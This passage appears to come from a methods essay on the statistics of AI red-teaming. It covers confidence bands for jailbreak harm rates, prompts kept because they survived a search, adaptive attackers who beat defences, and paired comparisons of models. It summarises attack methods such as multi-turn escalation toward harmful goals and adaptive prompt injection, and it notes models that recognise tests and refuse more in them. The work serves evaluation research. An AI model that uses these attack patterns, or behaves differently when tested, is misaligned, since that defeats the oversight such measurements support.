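A tester can also compute a clustered standard error from the data, without choosing a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the two scores are both above or both below the average. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, but on another it was only 10% larger.

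Neither adjustment gives a valid band for F. The correlation can differ at each threshold, so an effective number that is right for the mean may be wrong for the share of prompts with harm rates above one half. Kaur also describes using the effective number in a formula for independent trials as a rule of thumb. The table compares the options for a 95% band.

| Method | Half-width | Basis |
|---|---|---|
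| Treat all 200 prompts as independent | 9.6 points | Invalid if prompts from a template are related |
| Use the effective number, 36 | 22.5 points | Rule of thumb |
| Pick one prompt at random from each template | 30.4 points | Proved for any number of templates |
| Resample whole templates | Depends on the data | Proved only as the number of templates grows |

The third method is valid if the templates are independent draws from their source. The 20 prompts it picks are then independent too, so the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality applies with m = 20, for a population in which each sampled template counts equally. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) describes a similar method for prediction intervals, which Dunn and colleagues proved valid in samples of any size. The paper warns that the result can vary a lot with the random choice, because the method discards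 most of the data. The tester should draw the subset only once, since picking the most favourable of several would invalidate the band.

To resample whole templates, a computer draws 20 templates with replacement, keeps every prompt from each, recomputes the curve and repeats this thousands of times. The software described in *evalci* (2026) uses this approach for averages. So does *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tested defences against social engineering on 20 families of scenarios and cautions that its intervals are not guarantees about deployment.

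Twenty groups are few for this method. *GYROval* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% can have actual error rates of 8% to 12%. Resampling fails completely if no prompt succeeded, because every resample then gives the same curve and the interval has zero width.

Prompts written by one person are related in a similar way, especially if the person learns from each answer. Kaur counts an expert's whole series of adaptive attempts as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second independent trial would have to start over with a different person or random seed.

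### Prompts that survived a search

Many collections contain only prompts that worked during a search. Suppose a tester tries each prompt from a large source once and keeps those that succeed. A prompt's chance of being in the collection is then proportional to p. The table shows the effect if the source has the same success rates as the 200-prompt example.

| Success probability | Share of source | Share of kept prompts |
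|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 6% |
| 0.14 | 4% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 80% |

All the kept prompts succeeded in the search, so their observed rate is 100%. Fresh attempts with the same prompts would succeed 66% of the time, because some of the prompts succeeded in the search by luck. The 66% rate is right for the kept prompts but far above the source's 4%. More attempts with the kept prompts cannot close that gap, because the search discarded nearly all the prompts that rarely or never work.

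A fresh sample from the source would quickly reveal the bias. Among 20 new prompts, about one would have p = 0.80, compared with 16 of 20 prompts from the collection. If the tester had recorded how many prompts the search discarded, they could also have estimated the source's harm rate from the share it kept.

Automated attacks usually improve a prompt step by step, so the resulting prompts don't come from a fixed source. The tester can instead repeat the whole search and score the results on new requests. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) chooses the best attack from each search and scores it on 60 separate test items. Its intervals come from resampling both the searches and the items, so they account for the chance that another search would find a different attack. They apply only to the three attacking models in the study.

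A search guided by a judge can also favour prompts that trigger the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear rise in human-rated harm as attacks progressed, even for an attack that used a judge's scores to improve its prompts. StrongREJECT's initial screening may have hidden some of the rise, because it removed most refusals from the early stages. If the same judge scores fresh attempts, it could repeat its errors, so people should label at least some of the new answers.

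## Judging whether the sample speaks for untried attacks

A band computed from 200 prompts may describe a source that contains far more prompts than anyone could run. If a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens. A small random sample can still be informative about a source that large. Attackers are a harder problem than size, because they get their prompts from a different source and change the ones that fail.

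### Sampling from a huge source

If 4% of the prompts in a source have p above one half, a randomly drawn prompt has a 4% chance of being one of them, whether the source holds ten thousand prompts or 10^250. The width of the band therefore depends on m, the number of tested prompts, not on the size of the source. With 200 tested prompts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov half-width is 9.6 points for either source size.

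The tester needs a procedure that gives every prompt in the source a definite chance of selection, such as picking from a list with random numbers or having a language model write prompts under fixed instructions. The result holds only for that procedure. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which derives guarantees for automated judges, allows the source to contain jailbreak attempts. But changing the prompt source, the answering model or the sampling settings would require a new calculation with freshly labelled answers.

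When prompts aren't selected at random, the error depends on the size of the source and on the correlation between whether testers include a prompt and how well it works, as *the law of large populations* explains. Measured in standard errors of a random sample, the error is roughly that correlation times the square root of the number of prompts in the source. Suppose a source has a million prompts and testers slightly tend to overlook the dangerous ones, with a correlation of −0.005. Their average would be five standard errors too low. With the standard error from the 200-prompt example, that is about 5.6 points, which is more than the 4% harm rate.

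### When attackers use a different source

Suppose no prompt is more than w times as common among attackers' prompts as in the test source. Each prompt with p above t then adds at most w times as much to the attackers' share as to the source's share, so

share of attackers' prompts with p above t ≤ w × [1 − F(t)].

If none of 200 tested prompts has p above 0.5, the pointwise upper bound on the share of prompts in the source that do is 1.5%. For attackers with w = 20, the bound is 20 times as high, or 30%.

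The inequality holds at every threshold, so a tester can multiply all of a band's upper limits by w without lowering its confidence level. The table shows the result for Owen's band in the 200-prompt example.

| Threshold t | Upper limit in the source | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15.9% | 32% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 10.3% | 21% | 52% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 2.7% | 5% | 14% | 54% |

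The average harm rate has a tighter limit. It is highest when attackers use only the 1/w of source prompts with the highest p, each w times as often as in the test. With w = 10, the average is therefore at most the mean p over the worst tenth of prompts. That mean is 0.38 among the tested prompts and, by Owen's band, at most 0.85 in the source.

Real attackers could come close to these limits. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, 112 of the 876 prompts requested copyrighted text. For an attacker who sends only such prompts, w is 876/112, or 7.8, and the harm rate rises by almost exactly that factor, from 5.9% to 45.9%.

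In practice, evaluators have to assume a value for w. If role-play prompts make up 2% of the test and 40% of attacks, w is at least 20, but it could be much higher if one role-play prompt is especially popular. A checklist for designers in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes calibrating rates to how common each risk is in real use, which would help keep w low.

No finite w covers a kind of attack that the test source doesn't contain. If the tester never uses a certain language, prompts in that language have probability zero in the test source. The ratio is then infinite even if attackers rarely use that language, and drawing more prompts from the same source will never produce one in it. Kaur argues more generally that harm could be confined to prompts that the test source almost never produces and attackers nearly always use. A test with no harmful answers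 therefore puts no upper limit on the attackers' harm rate unless the tester assumes some link between the two sources.

One such assumption is a cap on the share of attacks that are of new kinds. If the cap is 5% and w is 2 for the rest, the 1.5% bound becomes 5% + 0.95 × 2 × 1.5%, or about 8%.

### Reweighting the tested prompts

Zollo and colleagues show how a tester can use a sample of attackers' prompts to correct a band computed on data from a different source, even if no one has judged the answers to those prompts.

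1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart, and use it to estimate how many times more common each scored prompt is among attackers.
2. Keep each scored prompt with probability equal to its ratio divided by b, where b is at least the largest ratio. The remaining prompts resemble a random sample of attackers' prompts.
3. Compute the band from the remaining prompts, and widen it to allow for errors in the estimated ratios.

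On average, only m/b of the m scored prompts remain. With b = 20, an average of 10 out of 200 prompts remain, and even the exact Kolmogorov-Smirnov band for 10 prompts has a half-width of 41 percentage points.

Zollo and colleagues had 40,000 scored requests from ordinary chatbot data and 38,961 unscored red-team requests. They wanted an upper bound on median toxicity for the red-team requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound computed from the ordinary requests alone was 0.00078, which failed because the measured median was 0.00083. Reweighting the ordinary requests raised the bound to 0.01541, which held but was almost 19 times the measured median. All three figures are close to zero, so the failure had little practical importance here.

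The method assumes that a given request is equally likely to cause harm in both sets. It also needs a sample of what attackers will send. Zollo and colleagues concede that a source of attacks would hardly be adversarial if a developer could easily anticipate it. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks. Developers can collect prompts in a trial release, but Jones and colleagues note that such data cannot account for changes over time. Their own forecasts assume a single source and attackers who don't adapt.

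### Ruling out rare harms

Even with the right source, a test can find no harm when the harm rate is low but not zero. If a tester tries each of m prompts once and none yields a harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate μ solves (1 − μ)^m = 0.05, which gives about 3/m because −ln 0.05 is about 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

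To rule out a harm rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million prompts with no harmful answer. Such low rates can matter because deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones and colleagues point out. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

Repeating the same prompts doesn't lower the upper bound on the harm rate for new ones. If 200 prompts each produce no harm in 50 attempts, prompts that always work could still make up 1.5% of the source, just as they could after one attempt each.

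### How much a clean result should change our minds

Kaur measures how strongly a test with no harmful answers favours a low harm rate over a higher one. Suppose a model's harm rate is either p or half of p. A test of m independent prompts with no harm multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^m.

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this is about 0.07, so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 14. With p = 0.1%, it is 0.77, so the odds fall by only 23%. The table gives the number of prompts needed to reduce the odds by a given factor.

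| Reduction in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The reduction in the odds that a regulator should require depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a regulator who starts with even odds should require a 100-fold reduction. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly test. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

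These prompt counts are for comparing a harm rate of p with a rate of half p. Half as many prompts would be enough if the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful answer. A stricter judge who counts borderline answers as harmful would find a higher rate, so finding no harmful answers would be more informative.

Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight public test suites, including the five in the table. The third column gives the chance that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful answers, and the last column gives the upper bound after such a result.

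| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean pass at 0.1% | 95% upper bound after a clean pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 78% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 12% | 0.14% |

At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. But if one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

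The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the harm rates, so it doesn't assess the quality of the prompts. The XSTest prompts in the audit are safe requests that models may wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither is meant to elicit harmful answers. The calculations also treat the prompts as independent, but related prompts would make a clean pass more likely at any harm rate.

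Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

### Certifying a defined source of conversations

A tester can define a source mathematically and sample from it instead of using a fixed suite. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, did this for conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful goal through milder questions. They took 68 goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons or similar dangers and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they assembled 100 related questions, which would allow about nine billion possible conversations of five questions.

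They defined four sources, each a rule for choosing the questions.

- **Random:** each question is a random choice, and has a 20% chance of coming with a jailbreak text in front of it.
- **Linked:** each question is similar in meaning to the next.
- **Linked, harmful ending:** the same, but the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** the next question tends to be closer to the goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused.

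For each goal and rule, they sampled 50 conversations, used GPT-4o to judge whether any answer gave away the harmful information, and computed an exact 95% interval for the success probability. The table gives the median limits of these intervals across the 40 cybercrime goals for five of the six models.

| Model | Random | Linked, harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% | 54% to 81% |
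| Mistral-Large | 65% to 89% | 53% to 81% | 57% to 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 31% to 60% | 32% to 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% | 20% to 47% |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7% | 0% to 11% | 0% to 7% |

The sources draw on the same questions, but their results differ greatly. Random questions with jailbreak texts worked best against DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b were much more vulnerable to coherent conversations. A tester who certified those two models only on the random source would have underestimated the risk from the other sources.

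An interval can still be valid when the attacks are adaptive. The adaptive rule is fixed in advance and every conversation starts afresh, so the 50 conversations are independent draws. But the interval doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different rule.

The intervals are too wide to show that a harm is rare. With 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7.1% even if no attack succeeds. Each interval also has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so about 80 of the 1,632 intervals (six models × 68 goals × four rules) could be wrong.

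Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with the success rates of fixed tests. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five points above the rate for single questions in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and rule, but more than five points above the rate for a fixed set of five-question conversations in only 22. Most of the gap therefore came from testing single questions instead of conversations, though they warn that the rates are not directly comparable.

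*BEAVER* (2025) certifies a quantity closer to F. It classifies each prompt as risky or not with a deterministic check of the model, then uses 300 random draws from a defined source to bound the share of prompts there that are risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy source were risky for each of five models. This is a lower limit on 1 − F(t) at one threshold.

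### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Real attackers can study a defence and search for whatever it misses, so their source depends on the defence. A value of w estimated before the defence existed may be far too low afterwards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

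Later tests of prompt injection found smaller but still large gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the success rate against the PIGuard defence rose from 5% with fixed attacks to 52% with adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model, but most of the defences that had done well on the fixed test let some adaptive attacks through. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the fixed test used 420 cases, while the adaptive test used only 40 that were already known to be vulnerable.

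The pattern also appears in recent commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the difference between adaptive and fixed attacks as its clearest result, and suggests that safety training has largely removed the well-known weaknesses that fixed attacks exploit.

Some defences hold up better against adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard*'s own defence kept adaptive success rates to 7% and 10% on two models, and raising the attacker's budget from 200 to 500 queries on one of them didn't change the conclusion. But with only 61 test cases, the Wilson interval for the lower rate runs from 3% to 16%. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), the share of attacks stopped fell only from 94% to 87% when the attackers adapted. None of 12 adaptive attempts to make the system authorise a forbidden action succeeded, but that alone would leave an upper bound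 of 22% on the success rate, even for attackers of the same kind. The stronger support comes from an exhaustive check of the system's design, which doesn't depend on sampling attacks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that earlier fixed tests measured resistance to known attacks, and that researchers misread the results as evidence of resistance to attackers. It warns that a newer class of defences, which work outside the model, has not yet undergone systematic, independent adaptive testing.

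Adaptive tests can provide strong evidence of safety if the attack succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against safe ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a whole adaptive campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. When p is 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful response to lower the odds as much. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, a tester has to run the same campaign on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result. A failed campaign is also weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

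### What a sampled rate still supports

A sampled rate is more useful as a lower bound on risk than as an upper bound. Anyone who can draw prompts from the tested source can achieve its harm rate, and a skilled attacker can probably do better. In the 200-prompt example, the lower limit of Owen's band for the share of prompts with p above one half is 0.9%. Even if the true share were that low, an attacker drawing from the same source would need about 110 prompts on average to find one with p above one half, provided the judge was right.

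The lower bound also implies a weaker one for a mixed group of attackers. If a tenth of their prompts come from the tested source, their overall harm rate is at least a tenth of the source's, whatever the other prompts are, including untested kinds of attack.

Repeating a test on the same source also shows whether a model has changed. A rising harm rate means that attacks of that kind now work better. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the developer may have blocked those attacks without making the model more resistant to others. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found that robustness had improved in some respects, worsened in others, and varied by category of harm. It therefore recommends retesting every version in every category. Drawing fresh prompts from the source each time would help show whether an improvement extends beyond the prompts the developer has already seen, but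 it wouldn't cover attacks outside the source.

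## Comparing two systems and reporting the result

Developers usually publish a harm rate to compare a model with its predecessor or a competitor. Both rates must measure the same thing for the comparison to be fair, and a larger sample does not fix a mismatch. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

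Comparing whole distributions also requires the same number of attempts per prompt. In the uniform system, where every prompt has p = 0.04, 66% of prompts never succeed in 10 attempts, but only 13% never succeed in 50. A tester who made 10 attempts per prompt on one copy of this system and 50 on an identical copy would find a 53-point difference in the share of prompts that never succeed.

### Separate prompts for each system

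Suppose a tester draws one random set of prompts for system A and another for system B, from the same source. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two empirical distributions,

D = max over t of |F̂_A(t) − F̂_B(t)|.

If both systems have the same F, the gap comes only from sampling error. The variance of a difference between independent estimates is the sum of their variances, so 1/m in the one-sample formula becomes 1/m_A + 1/m_B. In large samples, D then exceeds

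1.358 × √(1/m_A + 1/m_B)

at most 5% of the time. With 200 prompts on each side, the threshold is 0.136. A larger gap is evidence that the distributions differ.

Checking whether two separate 95% bands overlap is a much weaker test than testing the difference directly. With 200 prompts each, the bands separate only when the gap exceeds 19.2 points, so a tester who relied on them would miss gaps between 13.6 and 19.2 points that the direct test would detect.

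The test doesn't measure how large the true difference is. To bound it, the tester can give each curve a 97.5% band, with a half-width of 10.5 points. Then, with at least 95% confidence, the true difference in the share of prompts above a threshold is within 20.9 points of the observed difference, at all thresholds at once. This also holds if both systems are tested on the same prompts, because adding the two error probabilities doesn't require independence.

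### The same prompts for both systems

Most comparisons use the same prompts for both systems, which makes the 0.136 threshold too high. If the sample happens to contain too many strong prompts, both curves usually shift in the same direction, so the gap between them varies less than the formula assumes. As a result, the test misses real differences.

A paired analysis compares the two systems prompt by prompt. Suppose an update to the system in the 200-prompt example halves every prompt's success probability, so the harm rate falls from 4% to 2%. The table compares four analyses of this change, treating the success rates as exact.

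| Analysis | Observed change | Margin or threshold | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, as if from separate prompts | 2.0 points | ± 2.4 points | No |
| Harm rate, paired | 2.0 points | ± 1.1 points | Yes |
| Largest gap, as if from separate prompts | 12 points | 13.6 points | No |
| Largest gap, paired | 12 points | 6 points | Yes |

For the paired harm rate, the tester computes each prompt's change and divides the standard deviation of the 200 changes by √200 to get the standard error. The tester uses a swapping test for the paired gap.

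1. Compute the largest gap between the two empirical distributions.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt, and swap the two systems' results for that prompt if it lands heads.
3. Recompute the largest gap, and repeat the coin tosses thousands of times.
4. Conclude that the systems differ if at most 5% of these gaps are as large as the original one.

If the systems are interchangeable on every prompt, swapping their results doesn't change the probability of any outcome. In the example, the largest gap is between t = 0.01 and t = 0.02 and comes from 24 prompts whose rates fell from 0.02 to 0.01. Swapping the results for each of these prompts with probability 1/2 produces a gap of 6 points or more only 2.3% of the time.

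The margin of 1.1 points applies to new prompts. With 50 attempts per prompt for each version, the margin for the 200 tested prompts alone would be 0.3 points. The narrower margin is the right one if the goal is to compare the versions on only the tested prompts, which Ye allows for when two models face the same problems.

Pairing cannot correct for prompts that were selected because they worked against one of the systems. Suppose two systems both have the F from the 200-prompt example, but a prompt's harm rate on one system is unrelated to its harm rate on the other. If a tester keeps only prompts that succeeded in one attempt against the first system, fresh attempts will succeed 66% of the time against it and 4% against the second. The second system will look far safer, even though neither is safer overall.

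OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a fixed jailbreak test that uses prompts attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. This puts the older models at a disadvantage, and the card describes their lower refusal rates as expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That helps show whether Astra's robustness extends beyond its training, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

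### When one curve is lower, and when they cross

A lower curve means a more vulnerable system, because a smaller share of prompts is at or below each threshold. If A's curve is never above B's, and is below it somewhere, B is at least as safe by every measure that rises with p. B's harm rate is lower, and its best-of-N rate is no higher for any N. The chance that a prompt works every time is also no higher for B.

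Some prompts may still work better against B, and identifying them requires paired results. If attackers favour those prompts, B could be the more dangerous system in practice.

If two systems have the same harm rate but different distributions, their curves must cross, because the areas above them are equal. Suppose the system in the original example is system A, and a tester tries the same 200 prompts 50 times each against system B. The first table gives the counts for both.

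| Successes in 50 attempts | Prompts, system A | Prompts, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 120 |
| 1 | 24 | 40 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 8 | 0 |

Both systems produced 400 harmful answers, but the safer system depends on the measure.

| Measure | System A | System B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 4% | 4% | Equal |
| Prompts with an observed rate above 0.10 | 8% | 20% | A |
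| Prompts with an observed rate above 0.50 | 4% | 0% | B |
| Best-of-10 rate | 9.7% | 21.8% | A |
| Chance that all ten attempts succeed | 0.3% | 0% | B |

The curves cross at t = 0.18. A developer who worries about people retrying a refused request should prefer A, while one who worries about people selling reliable attacks should prefer B. The two systems are equally dangerous on average when attackers send each prompt once.

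The evidence is stronger below the crossing at t = 0.18 than above it. The largest gap is 20 points, at t = 0, which exceeds even the threshold for separate prompts. Above the crossing, B's advantage is only 4 points, too small for that test to detect. But a tester who chose the 0.50 threshold in advance could count the prompts that changed sides there. Eight prompts are above it for A and none for B, so all eight changes favour B. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%.

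Showing that two curves don't cross is harder. The observed curves may keep the same order everywhere even though the true curves cross near the top, where a sample contains few prompts.

### Comparisons by attack budget

OpenAI's card for Astra also reports a test with attackers that adapt over several turns. With a budget of N attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This success rate is one minus the best-of-N rate, and OpenAI plots it against N.

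Such a plot can contain a lot of information about F. If the attempts at each goal are independent, the success rate at budget N is E[(1 − p)^N]. Its values for every N from 1 to n determine the first n moments of F, which is all that n attempts per goal can tell us about F. A plot that shows only a few budgets or rounds its values contains less information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) applies the same kind of test to two smaller models. Both did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. This is stronger evidence than a better result at one budget, because rankings can reverse as attempts increase.

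Two systems' distributions can cross even when one system has a lower best-of-N rate for every N. Suppose 10% of prompts have p = 0.3 against system A, 5% have p = 0.5 against system B, and the rest never work. With one attempt, the rate is 3% for A and 2.5% for B. As N grows, the rates approach 10% and 5%, and B's is lower throughout. But only B has prompts with p above 0.4.

### What current reports leave out

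The table describes five tests that developers or evaluators published in late 2026. "Unit" means whatever the testers attacked repeatedly or counted as one case.

| Test | Unit | Attempts per unit | Main result | Missing information about the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra | Prompt | Not stated in the description | Refusal rate with 95% interval | Successes per prompt |
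| Gray Swan, prompt injection on GPT-6 Astra | Scenario | Up to 15 | Best-of-1, best-of-10 and best-of-15 rates | Successes per scenario |
| Anthropic, browser test of Fable 5.1 | Scenario | 10 | Attempt rate and scenario rate | Successes per scenario |
| Anthropic, coding test of Opus 5 | Scenario | 200 | Attempt rate and scenario rate | Successes per scenario |
| SecureBio, screening evasion on GPT-6.2 Astra | Request | Not stated in the summary | How often the model refused | Number of requests and results for each |

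The description of OpenAI's fixed test does not specify whether the 95% intervals apply to the prompts in the test or to new ones, and the choice can greatly change their width.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems with automated attacks, used 1,810 attacks from its earlier competitions. The best-of-15 rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts at each scenario are independent, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5% for Astra and from 2.1% to 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These ranges overlap, so the best-of-15 rates alone don't show which model did better on single attempts. OpenAI's plot of the best-of-1 rates is useful for that comparison.

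OpenAI reports on a separate page that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5%, which matches Gray Swan's figure for the same model only by coincidence. OpenAI's 8.5% is a share of requests for disallowed help, whereas Gray Swan's is the chance of hijacking an agent at least once in 15 attempts.

Anthropic published both attempt and scenario success rates for its injection tests, and together they limit how success rates can be distributed across scenarios. The browser test had 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios, with 29 successes spread over 10 scenarios. A scenario with an observed rate above one half has at least six successes. Four such scenarios would account for at least 24 successes, and the other six would add at least one each, for a total of at least 30, which is more than the 29 observed.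 So at most three scenarios, or 2.7%, had observed rates above one half, and possibly none did.

The coding test included 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. About 214 attempts succeeded, and these fell in 27 of the scenarios. By the same reasoning, at most one scenario had an observed rate above one half, so attacks worked only occasionally in most of the vulnerable scenarios. A list of 40 numbers, giving the successes in each scenario, would have shown this directly and provided the data for a confidence band.

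An older OpenAI evaluations page used goodness@0.1, which measures safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. This reflects safety against a determined attacker better than an average over techniques does, but it still combines all the prompts into one number.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which describes a model that Google has since replaced, refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for how the company evaluates safety. Someone comparing the two models would have to confirm that the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts stayed the same.

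### Which system the rate describes

A model's name no longer identifies the system under test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the production safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. A reader who compared these results with a competitor's could easily be comparing a model alone with a product that includes safeguards.

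Testing a model both with and without its system-level classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, can reveal weaknesses that one rate would hide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of several versions of one model. Every version with production safeguards refused all requests for help with evading biological screening, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A tester who had measured only the production system would have found a rate of zero both before and after the fix.

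The methods and full results are in a separate technical report, not in SecureBio's summary. The number of requests matters for interpreting "every". If the requests were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar requests that the model would answer would be 26% after ten refusals out of ten, and 1% after 300 out of 300.

A later version of a model can also be less resistant to jailbreaks than an earlier one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after finding "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A table pairing each prompt's results before and after the adjustment would show whether it made the models safer on the prompts that had become more dangerous or mainly made them refuse other prompts.

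If a model recognises tests and refuses more often in them than in real use, every harm rate in a red-team report will be too low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a score from 1 to 10 for how far a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These shares use only one threshold, so they don't show whether the order would be the same at 8. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

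### A report for the 200-prompt example

A tester can fit the main results of the running example into one table. The details of the source and the system are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 2.1 with production filters on, temperature 1 |
| Target population | Prompts that a named language model writes under the attached instructions |
| Sample | m = 200, drawn at random from a list of 20,000, with no shared templates |
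| Attempts | n = 50 per prompt, fixed in advance, each in a new conversation |
| Judge | Marked 2 of 200 harmless answers and 90 of 100 harmful answers as harmful, according to human labels |
| Harm rate | 4.0%; 95% interval 1.8% to 6.2% for new prompts and 3.8% to 4.2% for the tested ones |
| Harm rate after judge correction | 3.4%, plus or minus 2.9 points for new prompts |
| Best-of-10 rate | 9.7%; 95% interval 6.2% to 13.1% for new prompts |
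| Best-of-50 rate | 20%; 95% interval 15.0% to 26.1% for new prompts |
| Best-of-1,000 rate | Not measured; 10% to 99.9% without an assumption about F |
| Share of the source with p above t | 95% simultaneous band, not corrected for judge errors: 10.4% to 100% for t = 0, 0% to 47% for t = 0.02, 0% to 18.2% for t = 0.10, 0% to 13.6% for t = 0.50 and 0% to 9.8% for t = 0.90 |
| Raw counts | 0 successes: 160 prompts; 1: 24; 7: 8; 40: 8 |
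| Not covered | Attackers who adapt to refusals, and prompts from other sources |

The line of raw counts is the most useful to other researchers because they can use it to compute the share above another threshold, the best-of-N rate for any N up to 50, or a narrower band such as Owen's. If the prompts had shared templates, the tester would need to publish the counts separately for each template.

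Maple and colleagues point out that when a test covers several attack settings, reporting the result for each one takes little extra work, because anyone who has found the best setting has already run the others.

### How much to publish

A table of counts reveals almost nothing that would help an attacker. It shows that eight prompts each worked 40 times out of 50, but not what those prompts were. Other researchers can also use it to run a two-sample test against a system tested on separate prompts from the same source.

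A paired comparison needs the result for each prompt. The tester can give every prompt a random code and publish the code with the prompt's count of harmful responses. Anyone who later tests another system on the same private set can use the same codes, so readers can match the results without seeing the prompts. Codes for each prompt's template or author would also let readers account for related prompts.

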